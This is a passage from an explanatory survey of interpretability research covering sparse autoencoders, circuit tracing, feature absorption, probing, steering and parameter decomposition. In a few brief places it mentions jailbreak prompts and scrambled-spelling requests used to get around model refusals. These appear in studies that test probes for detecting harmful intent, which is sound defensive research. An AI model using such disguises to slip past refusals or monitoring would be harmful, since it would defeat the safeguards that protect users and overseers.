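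People can read too much into such arrangements. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined a prize-winning paper on the geometry of concepts and found that they could get similar results with random stand-ins. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so some tidy patterns will appear even if they mean nothing. Two of the five researchers, Lucius Bushnaq and Nandi Schoots, also co-wrote the survey, which treats geometry as a reason to doubt dictionaries.

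### Attention heads and representations across layers

Researchers developed sparse dictionary learning (SDL) for features in superposition across the neurons of a single layer. Transformers may also spread a representation across several attention heads or several layers. Sharkey and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to apply SDL to representations spread across heads. Crosscoders help with representations spread across layers, but it is hard to turn a crosscoder latent into a causal account of what each layer does.

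Attention is difficult to explain partly because how much a head draws on an earlier token depends on the vectors at both positions. An explanation in terms of latents therefore has to consider pairs of latents, one from each position. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active latents per token, so about 10,000 pairs of latents could affect how much each head draws on a single earlier token. They suggest that dictionaries trained on the attention layers themselves might make the task manageable.

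### Features of the activations and features of the model

The sixth criticism would apply even to a dictionary with no reconstruction error. A network's mechanisms are in its weights and nonlinear rules, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations only interact with them. Researchers need further analysis to learn what a mechanism does from a list of latents, and this analysis can take a lot of time and resources and depend on the choice of data.

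*Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a post by Chughtai and Bushnaq, gives the fullest version of this argument. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistical pattern of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. One way to find the first kind is to look for the shortest description of the activations, while finding the second would mean looking for the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Chughtai and Bushnaq claim that studying each layer's activations in isolation will tend to produce the first kind.

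In the simplest of their four examples, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The network treats the two numbers as independent and doesn't use the curve. A researcher who examines the activations will still find the curve and may think it important, although it reflects only the structure of the data.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) lends some support to this worry. These metrics measure how well a generated explanation of a latent matches the latent's activations. A random transformer has learned no mechanisms, so if one of its latents scores well, the score must come from something else, such as patterns in the text.

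Chughtai and Bushnaq's second example is a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE might cover it with 500 latents, one for each short segment, while the network might cover it with 100 directions, with finer resolution in the parts that matter for its later computations. Both dictionaries approximate the curve, and researchers can't tell from the activations alone which one the network uses.

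In the third example, a network represents red and blue squares and circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so its features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". Suppose that colour and shape lie along perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE can rebuild the vector for a red square by activating a "red" latent and a "square" latent at strength 1 each, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" latent does the same at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours one latent for each of the four combinations, and the resulting dictionary hides the network's separate use of colour and shape.

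Sparsity can also favour separate latents over combined ones. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, separate latents would need six active units and combined ones nine. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this, but argue that the network may use either scheme, regardless of which is sparser, and that only its later computations can show which one it uses.

In the last example, an MLP with ten neurons approximates the function x². The output weights combine the neurons along one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and nothing downstream uses the other nine directions. The important direction is hard to identify from the activations alone. A realistic layer might compute 80,000 functions with 40,000 neurons, so the groups of neurons for different functions would overlap. Latents trained on the activations might then look interpretable, because they roughly correspond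 to the different functions, yet interact with the next layer in ways that make little sense.

One reader of the post objected that an SAE may find the right underlying features but divide them up differently from the network. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, since they represent the activations perfectly and every feature of the model can be built as a linear combination of them. They added that if researchers must use the later computations to work out the model's features, that work is the whole job of a decomposition. The commenter answered that concepts people can read are valuable even if the network divides them differently, and that the effects of "red square" and "red circle" taken together should give the effect of "red" anyway. Another commenter proposed changing a latent's activation and checking whether the output responds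 as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted this as some evidence of a causal role, but asked how the test would distinguish a true feature of the model from a nearby direction.

The examples are hypothetical, and the authors concede that they don't have a conclusive argument, which is why they use "may" in the title. But they do identify something that an SAE on one layer cannot provide, however well it reconstructs the activations. The practical question is how much researchers can achieve by adding information about the computation.

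### How circuit tracing works

Transcoders were an early attempt to do this. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an SAE latent is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one latent's influence on another through an MLP block can produce a circuit too large to handle. Replacing the block with a transcoder lets researchers bypass the neurons and calculate the influence directly. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

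Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach into circuit tracing, which is the strongest reply so far to the complaint that dictionaries describe only activations. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents take their input from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

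where a₁ is the list of latent strengths at layer 1 and D₁,ℓ is the table that converts them into output at layer ℓ, and likewise for the other layers. Training minimises the squared error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty. One latent can then stand for a feature that the model repeats or amplifies over many layers.

The team next builds a replacement model by replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's predictions and leaving the attention blocks unchanged. This is a harsher test than using a dictionary at a single layer, because each layer receives slightly wrong input from earlier layers and the errors accumulate.

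To study a particular prompt, the researchers construct a more exact version called the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns, and the numbers that rescale the residual stream, at the values they had in the original model on that prompt, and add the reconstruction errors back in as constants. The output now matches the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the added constants, like error nodes, supply whatever the reconstruction missed.

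The attribution graph maps this local model. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. With the remaining nonlinear steps fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is the strength of the first multiplied by a weight. If a latent is active at strength 2 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to the other latent's input, and the total input is the sum of all such contributions. A raw graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. This typically makes the graph ten times smaller but loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.

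One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and contribute to an estimate of the sum. Others respond to the final digits, 6 and 9, and promote answers ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. The researchers tested this account by suppressing latents in the original model. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the latents for the final 9, the answer should have been 92 by the same reasoning, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the individual numbers.

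### How closely the replacement matches the original

Ameisen and colleagues ran the full replacement test on a small research model with 18 layers. Their largest transcoder for it had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, they used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

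A graph can also show how much of an output depends on error nodes. In the cross-layer graph for a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, only 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share was 37 per cent. Across a larger set of prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement, while adding latents helped less and less.

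Ameisen and colleagues separately tested what they call mechanistic faithfulness, meaning whether the replacement uses the same mechanisms as the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two responses had broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on the size of the effect. Adding latents can therefore improve reconstruction while making the account of the mechanism less faithful.

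Two details make the successful interventions less impressive. With attention fixed, changing one latent is almost bound to affect the latents directly connected to it as the graph predicts, since the effect and the prediction follow from the same weights. The real test is whether the graph predicts effects further along the chain. The researchers also often had to push a latent to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero didn't change the output enough. They suspect that their latents capture only part of the mechanisms involved.

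A graph built from cross-layer latents can even omit a mechanism that the model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", in the graph from separate transcoders, a chain of Copenhagen latents activates a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph merges the chain into a few early latents. This makes it easier to read, but it leaves out the reinforcing loop, which the original model may contain.

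### What attribution graphs miss

The most important omission is attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Earlier methods could find this reason. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it determined that the year beside B was right.

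Unusual inputs cause a different failure. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This is worrying for safety work because people who try to trick a model often use text unlike its training data.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the model's output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and other latents suppress them when a question concerns a familiar person. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to notice this suppression. They can do so by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", but only if they already suspect that such a mechanism exists.

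For these and other reasons, the team estimated that its graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Each graph also explains just one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues want to find connections that hold for every input, and had some success with two-digit addition. In general, though, the fixed weights between latents are hard to interpret because many large ones link latents that never seem to be active together.

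Circuit tracing goes well beyond the layer-by-layer analysis that Chughtai and Bushnaq criticized, but part of their argument still applies to it. They regarded transcoders and crosscoders as a step in the right direction but agreed with a commenter that standard versions share some of SAEs' defects. If an MLP only rotates a curve that the network doesn't use, a transcoder will still divide the curve into latents and link each one to its rotated counterpart. Splitting up the weights themselves, which Apollo Research was already attempting, might avoid this problem.

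Researchers outside Anthropic have since taken up the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a software library for finding such circuits, and connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can explore the graphs without writing code.

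## Do sparse dictionaries find the right features, and are they useful?

The survey's other two criticisms would apply even to a sparse dictionary that reconstructed activations perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability, so a dictionary can become sparser without becoming easier to understand. They also warn that a dictionary may lack the concepts its user needs. Later work mostly supports both points, and researchers who had worked on sparse autoencoders did much of it.

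### Splitting, composition and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one broad latent into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, and three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. They don't think this is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and some users will want the finer distinction.

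In feature composition, a sparse dictionary merges separate concepts into one latent. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's example, the sparsity penalty favours a single "red square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape.

Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to track a general concept but fails to activate in some apparently arbitrary cases, because a more specific latent also encodes the general concept in those cases. Suppose a model adds a direction a to its activations for every token that begins with L, and also adds a direction b for the word "lion". Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. The activation vector for "lion" is then a + b.

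A dictionary with one latent for a ("starts with L") and one for b ("lion") would be easy to interpret. On "lion", both latents are active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. But if the "lion" latent instead has the direction a + b, scaled to length 1, it can reconstruct the vector by itself at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with L" latent then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain a twice. The encoder can keep it off by measuring a − b instead of a, which gives 1 for other words that start with L and 1 − 1 = 0 for "lion".

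Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. Its "starts with L" latent activates on "lamp", "letter" and "London", but not on "lion". Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so they would not notice that "lion" is missing.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let p be the share of inputs that contain both the general and the specific feature, q the share that contain only the general one, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The expected total activity of the two latents is

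p(2 − δ) + q

which falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer as it takes over. If its length is fixed at 1, as is usual, the term 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers the loss whenever the specific feature occurs at all.

The proof doesn't show that training will find this solution, but experiments suggest it often does. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. Absorption also occurred when the overlap was imperfect. When the specific feature accompanied the general one 95 per cent of the time, the general latent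 had an activation of only 0.67 when both were present, although the general feature's true strength was 1.

### Absorption in a real model

In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, the same team found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false detections and missed cases, was 0.81 out of 1. The latent was inactive on "short", though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

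The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of letter information. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the component along the probe's direction, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the letter information in the "short" latent.

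Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes one for absorption. It describes a typical case as a "starts with S" latent that is active on 95 per cent of tokens starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5 per cent.

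Absorption does not explain every gap in a latent's coverage. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But in its sparsest ReLU dictionaries, with fewer than about 50 active latents per token, the best latents for a letter covered only 9 to 70 per cent of its tokens. No other latent absorbed the rest, so these dictionaries had not learned a latent for the letter.

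Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. A latent labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and someone using it to detect deception would have no easy way to find them.

### What a sparsity penalty overlooks

A sparsity target also does little to control how activity is distributed among latents. In a March 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a penalty on the number of active latents controls only how often latents are active on average. A dictionary can meet the target with a few latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and many that are hardly ever active. The frequent ones often seem uninterpretable.

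The usual interpretability scores can hide this because they give every latent equal weight. A dictionary could have thousands of latents for particular word pairs and a few uninterpretable ones for everything else, and its average score would still be high. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active. They also added a penalty on each latent's squared frequency, which removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

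One commenter doubted this was an improvement. A latent that activates often might be one direction of a multidimensional feature that really is active most of the time. Breaking such a latent into rarer ones could raise the interpretability score while making the dictionary a less accurate description of the model. The DeepMind researchers agreed that this was plausible.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest minimum description length as a possibly better target than sparsity, citing 2024 work by Ayonrinde and colleagues. Under this criterion, the best dictionary is the one that encodes the activations to a given accuracy in the fewest bits. The encoding has to identify each active latent and give its strength. Identifying one of K latents takes about log₂ K bits, so larger dictionaries need more bits per active latent. An ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't count these bits. For example, a dictionary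 with one latent for each of 8 billion activation vectors would be as sparse as possible, but identifying a latent would take about 33 bits.

Description length can also remove the reward for absorption. If the sender and receiver both know that "lion" starts with L, reporting that the "starts with L" latent is active adds no information, so a well-designed code need not use any bits for it. Composition loses its advantage for a similar reason. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, or about 3.2 bits, the same as naming one of nine combinations, and the dictionary of combinations is longer.

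These savings depend on the choice of code. Even the shortest description of the activations may use different features from those the network uses, which was Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection to studying activations in isolation. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no good enough proxy.

### Different training, different latents

The features a sparse dictionary finds depend on its training data, which is a reason to doubt that it recovers the model's own features. Sharkey and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, since a dictionary cannot learn a direction that is absent from its training sample. But it makes dictionaries less useful for finding rare and unexpected behaviour, because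 researchers may not have any text in which that behaviour occurs.

Dictionary size matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Sharkey, Bloom and Nanda worked on both this paper and the survey, so it is not an independent check on the survey. It used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 models.

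They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction had supplied information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse had duplicated information already there. Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 latents. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse on text where that latent was active. A small dictionary can therefore miss concepts entirely, as well as represent them too broadly.

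To find out whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the dictionary directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the other SAE's 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

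The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the network's activations, which suggests that large dictionaries often combine what small ones keep separate. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and it was also a sparse dictionary, so its parts may not be the model's basic units either. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist. They advise users to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

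Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialisation. They paired the latents of the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time maximising the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. In one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were.

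The cut-off of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, but it probably has little effect on the result, because most pairs were either very similar or clearly unrelated. Unshared latents could also be interpretable. One tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar latent. Even across nine runs, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one.

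Dictionaries trained from different random seeds overlapped more when they were trained longer or used the older ReLU design with a penalty on total activity, and less when they were larger. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a universal list of what the model uses. They also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between those dictionaries may overstate their stability.

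The debate about reproducibility continued in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* argued that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Probing for known concepts

A dictionary could be useful even if it is arbitrary, just as one set of categories can work for sorting library books even though others might work as well. Researchers therefore began to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

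One such task is classification, where an ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation vector and a sparse SAE probe uses only a few latents. If those latents matched the right concepts, the sparse probe might learn from fewer examples or be less affected by bad labels. Sharkey and colleagues mention an early success from 2024, when Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset.

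The same researchers became more pessimistic soon after the preprint came out. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could do about as well on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, including detecting poor datasets and misleading correlations. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the new results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions. According to Smith and colleagues, the probes rarely did better across a wide variety of datasets, and mainly when the labels were badly corrupted and perhaps when there was little data.

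Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a task that matters for safety, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful. For example, one asked only how many words a dangerous-looking request contained. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises not seen in training.

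They expected sparse probes to do well on the new examples, because an ordinary probe, which has access to every coordinate, can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a handful of interpretable latents might capture only what matters. But the ordinary probe did better, scoring above 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new examples.

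The team suspected that its dictionaries had been trained on too little chat data, so it trained them further on real chat responses. This closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar examples, which suggests the dictionaries had discarded some relevant information.

Other tests of SAE probes mostly gave similar results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and a study of biology-related misuse by Bricken and colleagues in which SAEs had a slight advantage because they made it easier to combine evidence from across a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that combine evidence this way did not consistently beat probes that use attention to combine tokens.

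After these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Its reasons included the probing experiment, absorption, missing features and disappointing results from other groups. The team did not think SAEs were useless, but it doubted that they would transform interpretability and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### Steering and the problem of labels

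Steering tests whether researchers can use a dictionary to control a model. They set a latent to a high value while the model writes and check whether the corresponding concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with prompting, finetuning and several methods that learn a direction from labelled examples. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had an SAE latent that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods had 144 examples per concept, written partly by a language model.

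Another language model gave each steered response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. This penalizes pushing a latent too far, which can fill a response with the concept but ruin its fluency and stop it from following the instruction.

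Prompting gave the best results, followed by finetuning. On a separate test of detecting concepts, one of the simplest methods was among the best. It takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. SAEs were not competitive on either test.

But a latent can fail a test like this because its label is wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic labels with human ones. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They removed latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept up to 50 matches at a time. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all of them.

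Chosen this way, SAE latents came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. Jørgensen and Hansen call their result a partial rebuttal, which seems fair, since it suggests that the earlier test understated what some latents can do. But steering still trailed prompting, and the procedure used labelled data to pick the most promising latents, though SAEs are supposed to make such data unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison with prompting may be unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that matters little to a user who only wants text about a given topic.

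### Discovery as the better use

Sam Marks, who led earlier work on circuits built from sparse dictionaries, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind post that probing was a poor test of SAEs. He thought even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and they might not. He saw the result as evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general on this task.

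A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a small deficit, but he thought a large one suggested that the dictionary had not found the right concept, either because the SAE was poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

Another commenter thought the test was biased towards the labellers' idea of harm. The model might have a slightly different concept that agrees with the labels 98 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the labels would learn the labellers' concept, while a good SAE would find the model's and score worse. The commenter thought a fairer test would compare how well each method predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but found it surprising that an ordinary probe carried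 over almost perfectly to new datasets if harmful intent depends so much on the labellers.

The most common defence of SAEs is that they are useful for finding concepts nobody has thought to label. Peng and colleagues make this case in a 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". A probe needs labelled examples, whereas an SAE gives users thousands of latents to search without labels, and they can study the interesting ones with other tools. Incomplete or unstable dictionaries are less of a problem for this purpose, because a lead can be useful even if another training run would have missed it.

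In a small example from the DeepMind project, the team compared harmful with harmless prompts and noticed that one of the best latents for telling them apart seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so every question in the data was harmless. The researchers corrected this before the main experiment, so the SAE probably improved the ordinary probes that later outperformed it. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest, so an SAE may not be necessary even for finding such flaws.

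Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He was more interested in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier relied on gender to guess people's occupations from their biographies, and his team removed gender-related latents without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the approach would work on harder ones. He maintained only that, in principle, interpretability could solve this kind of problem where almost no other technique can.

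### Better dictionaries and the position in 2026

Some of the defects may be fixable. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which nest dictionaries of several sizes inside one another and train the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations without the extra latents in the larger ones. A "starts with L" latent in a small dictionary then has to be active on "lion", because that dictionary may have no "lion" latent. They say this fairly minor change to the loss brought substantial improvements on both absorption and composition. They wanted future work to focus on such known defects instead of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

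Researchers had not settled these problems by late 2026. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported redundancy and hidden polysemanticity among latents, and polysemanticity was the problem that had led people to abandon neurons. The case for using SAEs to detect or control known concepts also remains weak, since even the favourable steering result from 2026 fell short of prompting. The case for using them to generate hypotheses is stronger, and circuit tracing uses sparse dictionaries in much this way. One participant in the DeepMind discussion liked that approach because it no longer depends on the latents being the model's true basis. He was less sure that it would produce better hypotheses than methods that only query the model from outside, which don't require training a dictionary first.

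## What other ways of taking a network apart does the survey propose?

Sharkey and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with sparse dictionaries to weak theory. Researchers train dictionaries to find a model's features, but nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, so there is no agreed standard for judging between dictionaries that disagree. Sharkey and colleagues don't think research has to wait for a definition, since a confused concept can still be useful. People bred animals for inherited traits long before anyone knew what a gene was.

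The survey also leaves open whether superposition is literally true or only a useful way to think about networks. If networks do store more features than they have dimensions, it at least makes sense to look for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. If they don't, some other description may fit networks better, and there may be better methods than dictionaries for finding it.

Most work on superposition is about how networks store features rather than how they compute with them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give a small example of such computation, a network trained to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Each function takes one number x and returns x + ReLU(x). With one neuron per function, the network would get 50 functions exactly right and ignore the others. The trained network did better by spreading each function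 over several neurons and using each neuron for several functions.

Braun and colleagues call this "compressed computation" because they could not establish whether it depends on sparse inputs, as superposition does. With a good theory of such computation, researchers might be able to work out a limit on how many features a model can learn. They would then have some idea of how large a dictionary should be, which they currently have to guess.

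### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. Goodfire, the company where Sharkey, Bushnaq and Dan Braun now work, calls the parameters a model's "source code". If all the weights form one long list θ, the aim is to find components, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Countless sets of components satisfy this equation, so Braun and colleagues add two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible. A neuron-by-neuron description satisfies the equation, but it is long and its parts are polysemantic. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

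Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons and layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that they form a single direction in the space of possible weights. Removing that direction from the weights should change the output when a prompt calls for the fact, but not otherwise.

The three features in a plane from the start of this reference show what a correct answer looks like. The network stores them with the matrix

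W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87]

where the semicolon separates the two rows and each column is one feature's direction. The natural components are three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero:

P₁ = [1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0]
P₂ = [0, −0.5, 0; 0, 0.87, 0]
P₃ = [0, 0, −0.5; 0, 0, −0.87]

P₁, P₂ and P₃ add up to W. If only feature 1 is active, the full network's readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 1, 0 and 0. With P₁ alone in place of W, the readouts are 1, 0 and 0 even before the rectifier, so the network didn't need P₂ or P₃ on this input. If features 1 and 2 are both active, P₁ + P₂ gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as the full network. Each component is also as simple as a nonzero matrix can be. It has rank one, meaning it reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Older techniques such as singular value decomposition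 could not find these three components, because they return at most as many components as the matrix has independent rows, and W has only two.

Braun and colleagues search for such components with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference from the original output. Other penalties push the components to add up to θ and to have low rank.

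On a network with five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the average similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 7 per cent too short. APD also found components for all 100 functions in the 50-neuron network, though some components partly handled a second function.

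### Testing components by removing them

APD was hard to use even on toy models. It worked only for a narrow range of settings, and users had to choose k, which they would not normally know for a real network. Each component was also as large as the whole network, so storing 10,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would mean storing 670 billion numbers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the memory required by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A matrix with 768 columns and 3,072 rows has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one piece needs only 3,840 numbers, one for each column and row. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped into larger components later.

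Their method, SPD, also replaces the gradient estimates with a more direct test of whether the network needs a subcomponent. A small auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

m = g + (1 − g)r

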